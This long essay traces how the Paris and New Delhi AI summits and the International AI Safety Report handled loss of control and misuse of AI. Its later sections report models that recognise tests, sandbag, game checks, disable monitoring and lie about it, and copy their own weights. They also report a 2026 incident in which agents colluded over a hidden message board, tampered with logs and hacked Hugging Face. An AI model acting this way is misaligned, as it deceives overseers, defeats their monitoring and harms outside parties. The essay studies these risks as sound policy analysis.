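France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) with partner agencies from 18 other countries, including Canada, Germany, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not China or the United States. This is probably the cybersecurity agreement that Twycross had in mind. The agencies write that AI already makes phishing and malicious code easier to produce, and they call for governments to track malicious use. Most of the document concerns attacks on AI systems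 themselves, such as "poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model. The agencies also warn of "evasion", by which they mean feeding a system altered inputs to make it misbehave, not the evasion of human oversight that worried ministers at Seoul.

The same document comes closer than the main statement to describing passive loss of control. The agencies warn that poorly trained staff may rely too much on automation and fail to notice when a system behaves oddly. Over the long term, an organisation could reach "lock-in", in which people can no longer take over the work if the AI fails. A highly automated factory would be especially exposed. The agencies advise organisations to match a system's autonomy to the risks, to have people approve its actions where necessary, and to plan for operating without it. This advice is for individual organisations, and the agencies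 do not consider whether a whole society could become locked in.

Twenty-six mainly European states signed a third text, the Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems, according to HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*. The declaration applies to military systems, which the main statement does not cover.

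## How the change of emphasis at Paris was read

Most commentators agreed that the Paris summit gave safety less attention than Bletchley or Seoul had. Some saw this as a retreat from safety, some as an overdue correction, and others as the effect of countries competing for investment. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggested a turn towards security.

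Any explanation also has to account for the statement's near-silence on misuse, for which there was much better evidence than for loss of control.

### A retreat from safety

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the most detailed accounts of what was missing. In a statement on the company's website, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said the next one should prioritize three subjects: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on the economy. The security risks he named were misuse by non-state actors, for example to make biological weapons, and "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems". He cited the International AI Safety Report on "loss of control" and added that Anthropic's own research had found that models could deceive users and pursue unintended goals unless developers trained them very carefully.

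Amodei wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans and to help measure AI systems' dangerous abilities, including through outside testers. Anthropic had published such a plan in 2023, so it would have found compliance easier than a company without one. But his main argument was about time. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

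Other critics also mentioned loss of control together with misuse. The commentator Daniel Eth, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, objected that the statement had "completely sidelined" loss of control and the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, quoted the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on misuse and "issues of control" and pointed out that France had signed the declaration.

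According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign the text, which it found extremely vague and unambitious. Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained of weak wording and the failure to address security threats. He came closest to naming loss of control when he asked the next summit to work towards "secure, controllable, and beneficial AI".

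Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have both written extensively about loss of control, commented in more general terms. Bengio wrote on X that AI "poses major risks" and that the summit had missed an opportunity to take them seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Transformer reported that Russell called the statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Catastrophic risks include engineered pandemics as well as loss of control, so his remark doesn't show which omission troubled him more.

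Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI complained to Transformer about inaction on "AI risk", then singled out superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was concerned with safety more broadly. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, she criticised the lack of any way to hold technology companies accountable for harms.

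None of these critics complained only about the omission of loss of control. Those who were specific usually also mentioned weapons or other security threats, and regarded the two omissions as a single failure.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, said the summit's organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussion of risk. Sessions on the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room, and participants hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, also published by RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet described banners in the main hall with the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

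In one respect, these details are better evidence of the hosts' priorities than the statement is, because France needed far less agreement from other governments to choose rooms and banners. They are weaker evidence of the other signatories' priorities, because most of those signatories had little say in the programme.

### The case for a wider agenda

The French organisers said openly that they wanted to change the subject. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy, said in an AFP report carried by Taipei Times (2025). In her own article, Bouverot (2025) lists "a loss of control" among the concerns AI raises, alongside concentrations of power, jobs and the environment. She may have meant society's control over the technology, since she opens by arguing that AI "must be mastered and directed toward shared progress".

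Transformer reported Bouverot's view that there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks. This view is a better argument for leaving out loss of control than for leaving out misuse. By her standard, biological misuse deserved at least a mention, because the Report had test results on it.

There is also a different argument for the French approach. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that France would have to persuade others that it was worth resisting the American and British "securitization" of AI. If governments treated advanced AI mainly as a security problem, other countries might have to accept strict rules in exchange for access, and development might end up concentrated in a few places. A government that held this view would have reason to play down both terrorists' use of chatbots and loss of control. Carnegie also warned that France would need to show that it was not simply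 protecting its own AI companies.

An article published by eTrade for all, an initiative on digital trade in developing countries, was especially enthusiastic about the change, calling it "not a step back but a leap forward", away from speculative long-term risks and towards jobs, innovation and the public good. It praised the statement's call to avoid market concentration and its insistence that countries must own their AI strategies. The signatories "noted" companies' safety commitments, which the article described as just short of ignoring them. Its author agreed with critics that the statement offered little on safety, but did not regret this.

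Others welcomed what the summit had added. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who took part, found the chance to discuss what people want from AI "like a breath of fresh air" (Acemoglu, 2025). Laura Kupe, a visiting scholar at New America, said she hoped countries such as South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria would become "key architects" of AI policy (*An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, New America, 2025). Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the new public interest foundation Current AI and the sustainability coalition mattered far more than the communiqué, because they came with institutions and money.

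Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, called the move away from talk of existential threats "a welcome shift". They still considered the summit a missed opportunity but, unlike Amodei, they did so because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. New America reported that Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance also spoke of a missed opportunity, in his case to address global inequalities. One can therefore infer little about a speaker's position from the phrase without knowing what they think the summit missed.

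Some people who worked on present harms were also dissatisfied. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the communiqué did not "adequately speak to" real-world risks and harms. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique liked the planned observatory on AI's energy use, but said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, thought the sustainability of AI had become a lasting subject of international politics. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, complained that discussions too often treated AI as a tool for sustainability and overlooked the strain it puts on the climate. If France meant to shift attention from distant dangers to present ones, it did so more fully for energy and access than for bias or rights.

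In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, separated the two risks more sharply than anyone else. He wanted governments to drop what he called speculative existential risks and concentrate on three dangers he considered real: amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and cyberattacks. He saw Paris as a "refocus" on such dangers. He regretted that the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed, because their signatures would have confirmed the demotion of existential risk. Wildeford and Mowshowitz thought that demotion was dangerous and were glad the two countries had refused.

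The statement does not support MacCarthy's interpretation. Of his three dangers, only disinformation appears in it, under the heading of information integrity, and it contains nothing on testing models for the other two. The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* has the same problem. It approved of governments' move away from "unrealistic risks" and said officials were turning to security, misuse and bias, among other concerns. Some were, but they did not put this in the main Paris text.

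### Vance's speech and the competition for investment

Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference and that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. In the speech's most quoted line, he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

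Vance qualified this by saying that his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025). In an extract in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he also accused foreign adversaries of having "weaponized AI software" to watch users and censor speech, and of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. He promised to block such efforts.

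Vance also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company. Tasioulas and colleagues took the point seriously and added that it was also a reason to act against monopolies, which the Paris statement supports but the Trump administration might not. Wildeford and Mowshowitz disputed the premise, arguing that the largest technology companies generally lobby against regulation. If they are right, the companies Vance distrusted had little reason to object to facing fewer demands at the summit.

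American business groups and free-market advocates welcomed Vance's remarks. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting regulation based on precaution. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift". According to Computer Weekly, Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data saw in them a deregulatory "race-to-the-bottom". She noted that Vance had championed competition and workers' voices, which she thought needed regulation to protect them.

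European leaders had their own reasons to stress opportunity. Macron promoted France as a centre for AI with a commitment of €109 billion, according to Fortune (2025). CSIS reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a total of €200 billion for Europe, with €150 billion from a private initiative of more than 60 companies and investors and €50 billion from the Commission. Campos and Touzet, writing for RUSI, compared these sums with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project in the United States and $137 billion from the Bank of China, and argued that an investment race was likely to increase the risks.

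Axios found the same mood among executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". OpenAI executives said that in private meetings government leaders cared more about getting large data centres built in their countries than about safety. OpenAI has an interest in building data centres, but the leaders' public speeches were consistent with its executives' account.

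CSIS thought the summit showed that AI had become a source of geopolitical competition when it might have been a reason to cooperate. It observed that Vance and Macron disagreed about multilateral agreements but both played down risks and rights and promoted investment. Faisal Lalani, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told New America that AI had become "a proxy for geopolitical power". According to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, Fu Ying, a former Chinese official, had a testy exchange with Bengio and said that tension with the United States was hindering work on safety.

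Transformer suspected a narrower national interest and accused Macron of turning the summit into a showcase for French companies, above all Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been France's digital minister. Wildeford also saw the summit as mainly a successful French fundraising campaign, but he approved of the investment because he wanted several democracies to be able to build advanced AI.

The change appeared in policy as well as in speeches. Shortly after the summit, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue companies for harm caused by AI. Critics in industry and politics, including Vance, had argued that excessive regulation would discourage investment.

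### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is almost entirely about misuse. It says the name reflects a focus on how people can use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

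The release does not mention loss of control, but it does not end any work on it either. The only topics it rules out are bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He repeated the list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, then turned to "the risks of tomorrow". Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that without people directing AI models, risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them and the institute would be "critical to this mission". In a letter of the same date to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle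 (2025) used nearly the same words about risks from models.

Kyle did not use the phrase "loss of control" in either document, though Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". By the minister's account, the institute's remit therefore still included loss of control in February 2025. But the government chose to advertise and expand its work on misuse, which received a new team and a partner ministry, and covered risks from the models themselves in a paragraph. Neither document gives staff numbers or budgets, so they cannot show whether the balance of the institute's work changed.

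Outside observers read the new name differently. MacCarthy, whose article appeared on the same day as Kyle's statement, thought it matched the institute's public image to its actual work on misuse, and worried only that bias might get less attention. UKAuthority reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was disappointed that the government "appears to be pivoting away" from safety. The AI Now Institute took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI. On that view, "security" would mean using AI to defend the state as much as protecting the public from AI.

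The renaming also affected how people interpreted Britain's refusal to sign at Paris. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal could show that Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Lalani thought Britain probably feared losing American cooperation with its institutes. Tasioulas and colleagues likewise attributed the refusal to alignment with Washington, and also to an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. A security institute would suit any of these motives, because it could continue the testing that began after Bletchley under a name more acceptable to an American administration that disliked talk of safety.

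### Why misuse disappeared too

The "science fiction" argument explains why the Paris declaration omitted loss of control, but not why it also omitted misuse. Governments could have reused the Seoul paragraph on chemical and biological weapons, and the organisers' own press kit had promised work on malicious use.

A turn towards security would have made misuse more prominent, so this explanation fits the Paris statement worst. It does fit Britain's behaviour, because a government preoccupied with weapons and cyberattacks had good reason to complain, as Downing Street did, that the text avoided "harder questions" about national security.

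The idea of a general retreat from safety fits both omissions, but it mostly restates them without explaining why governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 no longer wanted to. It also does not easily explain the promise on information integrity.

A wider agenda explains why safety received less space, but it doesn't explain why misuse was left out entirely. The signatories addressed linguistic diversity and intellectual property, and could have added a sentence about weapons without cutting either. The fear of "securitization" that Carnegie described would explain the silence on both risks. But Carnegie was writing about French strategy seven months before the summit, and organisers with that fear would be unlikely to plan a large cyber crisis exercise.

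Competition for investment would also give a host reason to leave out both misuse and loss of control. Both risks lead to similar demands on developers, such as testing the most advanced models before release and holding back dangerous ones, and a host courting those developers might prefer not to raise the subject. However, the signatories did warn about market concentration, a warning the biggest investors would not have welcomed. It may still have suited France, whose leading AI company was competing with much larger American ones.

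Rivalry between states explains less of the change at Paris. Governments could not easily have agreed on a sentence accusing one another of misusing AI, but the Seoul wording avoided that problem by referring to non-state actors, and China and the United States had both accepted a warning about misuse at Bletchley. The United States reportedly demanded that existential risk be left out, but that demand would not have covered ordinary misuse.

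Galissaire offered a simpler explanation, that texts negotiated by many countries tend to sink to "the smallest common denominator". More governments took part than at either earlier summit, so this tendency probably mattered. But the passage on safety was already final in the draft of 30 January, so last-minute bargaining did not weaken it.

The hosts most likely wanted to move the summit away from the dangers of frontier AI altogether, both to widen the agenda and to attract investment. The statement cannot show which motive was stronger. Either would have led them to drop the warnings about misuse and loss of control together, whatever they thought of the evidence for each.

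### Forecasts of regret

Some critics concluded that the summits were no longer the right place for this work. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals, because an agenda combining extreme risks, investment and inclusion would produce weak results on all of them. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, which he thought the United States would accept more readily. Campos and Touzet relayed a proposal to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI's benefits to the public. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end.

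Nearly all these judgements date from the month after the summit, before anyone could check the forecasts behind them. In a podcast interview quoted by Reece (2025), Amodei said that in 2026 and 2027 some of those at the conference "are going to look like fools". Wildeford expected France to regret dismissing the International AI Safety Report. He also predicted that the consensus of 2026 would again be "quite different", just as opinion on COVID had swung from dismissing the threat to expecting permanent upheaval, both of which proved wrong.

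Russell made much the same complaint a year later, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He called the lack of AI regulation a failure and compared the prevailing approach to safety with Russian roulette, according to *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit*.

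## The 2025 updates and the 2026 edition of the Report

The experts behind the Report kept working after the Paris summit, and by the autumn of 2025 they had decided that AI was changing too fast for one edition a year, as the Report's leaders explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They added two shorter Key Updates, which came out on 15 October and 25 November according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. No further Key Update seems to have appeared since. The Australian government still counted only two when it revised its page on the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) in June 2026.

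### Control in the two Key Updates

In October, Bengio discussed control in a short section on monitoring. Some models could apparently tell when someone was testing them and behaved differently. Such behaviour, which the January edition had raised as a possibility, could make companies or users more likely to lose control of a system after release. Bengio cautioned that there were only a few demonstrations, most of them in laboratories, and that other researchers had found models were not yet skilled enough at misleading testers to cause harm in ordinary use.

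Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can read these steps for signs of trouble, but experiments have shown that they do not always match how the model arrived at its answer.

The October update also reports on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which matters for control. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For the best agents on a set of software and reasoning tasks, the horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, doubling about every four and a half months. Agents did much worse in more realistic settings. The best ones completed only 30% of 175 workplace tasks in a simulated small software company.

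*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), published the following month, covers safeguards. It has no section on loss of control, but several of its findings bear on it. One is that if developers correct a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still behave badly. Supervisors would then lose one of their few ways of spotting a problem early.

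People were also finding it harder to oversee agents that act quickly in complicated environments. Some developers now make users approve an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. This helps against active loss of control, but much less against the passive kind, because a busy user may approve every plan without reading it.

Another result shows that training a model on a narrow task can cause broader misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned some models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A developer who adjusts a model for one purpose could therefore change its behaviour in areas that nobody thinks to check.

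Attackers who had ten tries at getting harmful instructions past a leading model's safeguards against misuse succeeded about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues, who gave no similar figure for safeguards against a system that evades oversight without anyone's instruction.

### A new definition and a third condition

Under the 2025 edition's definition, people have lost control of a system if they have no clear path to regaining it. In the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues instead require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose copies of a system had spread through the world's data centres, and governments could remove them only by switching most of those centres off for a month. Governments would have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one. This case plainly meets the new definition but arguably not the old one. The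 executive summary still uses the older phrase, so a minister who reads only the summary will get a slightly different idea of the risk.

In the 2025 edition, active loss of control depended on a system's capabilities and its propensity to use them. The 2026 edition adds a third condition, the deployment environment, which is the job people give a system and the technical and institutional setting in which it does that job. For example, an electricity company would be deploying the same model in two environments if it used the model both to answer customers' questions about bills and to maintain the software that runs the grid.

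| Feature | Answering questions about bills | Maintaining the grid's software |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: the importance of the processes the system touches | An error produces a wrong bill | An error could cut off a city's electricity |
| Access: the resources and channels through which it can affect the world | A chat window | The internet, the company's servers and its cloud computing account |
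| Permissions: the actions it has authority to take | Writing replies | Running code, opening accounts and starting new machines |

The model has the same abilities and tendencies in both jobs, but only the second gives it much chance to do severe damage. A company can therefore reduce the risk by limiting where and how it uses a system, even while researchers do not know how to align it reliably. Governments could also set rules about this, though Bengio and colleagues point out that keeping AI out of critical work would mean giving up some of its benefits.

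This approach has two weaknesses. Competition may push a company to grant its agents more access than it would like, and a system might obtain access that nobody gave it. The third condition covers the second possibility, because it includes environments in which a system has the necessary access or "can gain" it.

The list of relevant capabilities also changed, from the ten Bengio listed in 2025 to seven in the new table. "Oversight evasion", meaning behaviour that gets round monitoring or disables it, has replaced "scheming". Testers can observe this behaviour, which makes it easier to measure. Offensive hacking, AI development and general research no longer have their own entries. However, the Report calls the table a selection and discusses offensive abilities elsewhere in the chapter, so it has not ruled them out.

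### The laboratory evidence

Much of the new evidence is about testing. Both outside evaluators and AI companies found that leading models were starting to recognise tests reliably. In extracts from evaluations of OpenAI's o3, for instance, the model's chain of thought mentioned that the task might be a test. In some other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. A model that did this outside the laboratory could seem less capable than it was.

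Reward hacking, the gaming of objectives that the interim edition had described, also makes tests less reliable. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program might alter the check meant to detect the fault. By 2026 this was affecting the evaluations themselves, so dangerous abilities or tendencies could go unnoticed until a model was in use. Training had reduced reward hacking but not ended it, and penalising it sometimes led models to hide it better.

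Some experiments have tested more directly whether models would work against supervision. In the laboratory, models have disabled simulated monitoring and later given false accounts of what they had done, but the researchers had told them to reach their goal "at all costs". The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the models could do this, but weaker evidence that they would do it without such an instruction.

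The evidence on long tasks was less worrying. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but from a very low starting point. The most capable systems completed software tasks of just over two hours half the time, and reached an 80% success rate only on much simpler tasks of about 25 minutes. Reliability matters in a scenario that requires many steps. An agent that has an even chance at each of ten consecutive tasks, and cannot recover from failure, will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. The agents of 2025 also lost track of their progress, and a pop-up advertisement could ruin an entire task.

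The UK AI Security Institute tested two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on the separate skills a system would need to copy itself to other machines. Both did well at obtaining computing power but had uneven results on other tasks. For example, according to Bengio and colleagues, models could not reliably pass cloud computing companies' identity checks. In at least one other laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The 2026 edition lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among current systems, so the British tests were already somewhat out of date in February 2026.

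The Report therefore concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In laboratories, models showed early forms of several relevant abilities, but they usually failed in basic ways or someone noticed what they were doing. A real loss of control would also require a system to combine those abilities over a long period outside the laboratory, where conditions change.

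Bengio sounded more alarmed in an interview before the launch. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to signs such as deception and test recognition, which researchers had by then observed. The chapter's conclusion is about complete loss-of-control scenarios, which had not been observed, so the two statements are consistent, although each gives a very different impression when read alone.

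Bengio spoke about the edition again at the New Delhi summit on 20 February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that he named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a main change since the previous edition. Josephine Teo of Singapore was on the same panel. Her group at Bletchley had found AI systems easy to control partly because they needed human prompting and failed at long plans, but both reasons had weakened by 2026.

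Almost two years after ministers promised in Seoul to work on thresholds, nobody had settled what level of ability would be dangerous. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists this among the main gaps in the evidence, along with a shortage of detailed accounts of how a loss of control would unfold. Even if experts agreed on thresholds, abilities might combine in unexpected ways, making it hard to tell when a model had crossed one.

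### Cyberattacks and biological misuse

The same edition has stronger evidence on misuse, especially cyberattacks, because some of it comes from real crimes. Criminal groups and government-linked attackers were already using AI. In November 2025, an AI company reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in one intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. But Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, since better detection could also explain a rise in reported attacks.

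In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, an AI system found 77% of the security flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The executive summary describes the flaws as "present in real software", which is accurate but easy to misread, and the chapter on cyberattacks explains that they were planted. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many unknown flaws a system would find in ordinary programs. Results elsewhere were uneven, with one system finishing in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but failing to solve any of the challenges in a professional one.

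The best evidence on biological weapons compares AI with experts, or people who have AI with people who have only the internet. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. In one study, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did with harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. It remained unclear how much practical obstacles would still hold back someone who used AI to try to make a weapon.

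In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They responded to the evidence dilemma by acting early. Their precautions did not extend to specialised biological AI tools, and a survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

The edition assesses misuse and loss of control differently partly because they require AI to do different amounts of the work. A criminal can use a system that handles most of an attack and do the rest personally, such as choosing a target or recovering from a mistake. In an active loss of control, the system has to manage everything without human help. An agent that loses track of a long task may thus be useful to a hacker and still be far from escaping human control. The same weakness explains why the edition,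 in February 2026, could report no cyberattack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish without people. Progress on long tasks would therefore increase both risks.

### Emerging risks and the narrower scope

The 2026 edition covers fewer subjects than its predecessor. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer covers bias, environmental effects, privacy or copyright. Bengio explains in a foreword that he made the change after extensive consultation, and that it should help the edition complement the work of the United Nations scientific panel. The edition also says that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited.

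The 2026 edition supports its narrower scope by citing the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The new edition is also, in a sense, closer to the narrow review that the UK government requested in 2023 than the broad 2025 edition was.

The Bletchley Declaration allows the Report's new scope, but Bengio and colleagues could also have cited it for a wider one. In the declaration, governments affirmed the urgency of addressing bias and privacy, in firmer language than they used about frontier AI. The Report acknowledges that the declaration recognised these wider concerns, but leaves them to others. It also keeps the labour market and human autonomy, which the declaration's paragraph on frontier AI does not mention.

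The change gives loss of control a larger share of a more focused document. But critics who think governments worry too much about speculative dangers can now point out that the Report kept loss of control, which it describes as hypothetical, and dropped bias, which is already harming people.

Neither of the ministers who introduced the edition mentioned loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, linked safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Bengio did not mention loss of control in his own foreword either, so it would be wrong to read much into the ministers' omission.

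### The missing American nominee

The United States probably left the Expert Advisory Panel late in the work on the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition and both Key Updates describe a panel from 30 countries, but Bengio counts 29 on his page about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only if it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

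Bengio confirmed at the time of publication that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to endorse the final one. The American government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce, which had represented it in 2025, did not answer a journalist's questions. The United States may have objected to something in the text. It may also have been avoiding international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The second explanation is weaker because the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration about two weeks after the Report was published. It might still have preferred a declaration about the benefits of AI to a scientific report about its risks.

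The US absence made little difference to the content. Panel members have no veto, American officials had already commented, and many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities. OpenAI also joined the industry reviewers for the first time. The loss is mainly political, because the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies no longer supports the document meant to give all governments a common view of the evidence.

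### What has happened since the cut-off

The finding that current systems could not cause a loss of control drew on evidence from before December 2025. New evidence came in early 2026, when METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In a rogue deployment, an agent operates without its developer's permission. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary of the results, these agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments but could not have kept them going against serious security measures.

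METR's three terms correspond closely to the Report's three conditions of capability, propensity and environment. By early 2026, all three were plausibly present on a small scale. The defining feature of a loss of control, that people cannot easily stop it, was missing.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

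Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the others. But according to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. Within four hours, they developed a cheat for the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and 700 agents joined it. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. At least one agent identified the plan as malicious and took no part.

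The incident made some of the 2026 edition's statements about the limits of AI out of date. The edition reported that oversight evasion had been found mostly in laboratory demonstrations, often ones designed to produce it. In the incident, many instances of evasion arose unplanned and harmed an outside company. The edition said that agents could not sustain long sequences of actions, but these agents worked together for days. It reported no known AI attack without people in the loop, and the incident appears to have been one. The incident also shows the weakness of relying on restrictions in the deployment environment, because the agents gained access that OpenAI had tried to deny them.

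The agents were reward hacking, a more ordinary motive than in most stories about loss of control. The edition treats reward hacking mainly as a problem for the accuracy of tests, but in July it led to a crime against a third party. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, noted that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

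Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the agents "escaped [OpenAI's] control". That is right in everyday language, but the incident was not a loss of control as the Report defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The investigators could read the agents' messages and reconstruct what had happened, and OpenAI published its own account in late August. An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence nonetheless called the case "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

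Agents have also become better at long tasks, and now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This roughly matches the earlier trend, since a horizon of just over two hours in October 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach a little over eight hours in December 2026. The edition's remark that agents could not reliably automate long or complex tasks is out of date, at least for software. Agents have also improved at hacking. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model scanned the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and found 948 flaws that could let an attacker gain extra privileges, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

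In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety*, the institute also warned British policymakers that methods of monitoring AI were advancing too slowly to keep up with the models.

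The 96% figure weakens the evidence that people have relied on for reassurance, because if a model nearly always suspects that it is being tested, testers cannot easily observe how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The figure does not measure deception, since a model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. This is a bigger problem for claims about propensity than about capability. Low scores could be deliberate, but when agents fail at work that their users want done, the most likely explanation is that they cannot do it.

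None of this proves that AI systems can now cause a loss of control in the Report's sense. Nobody has shown that a system could survive a determined effort to remove it. The later assessment that comes closest to answering the question is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and it gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

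METR therefore gave much the same reason for reassurance as Bengio and colleagues had in February. How long that reason will hold depends on how quickly AI improves. METR also found, as AI Forecast Ledger reported, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR identified the company's extensive use of AI in its own research as the likely cause.

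## How the Report records expert disagreement on loss of control

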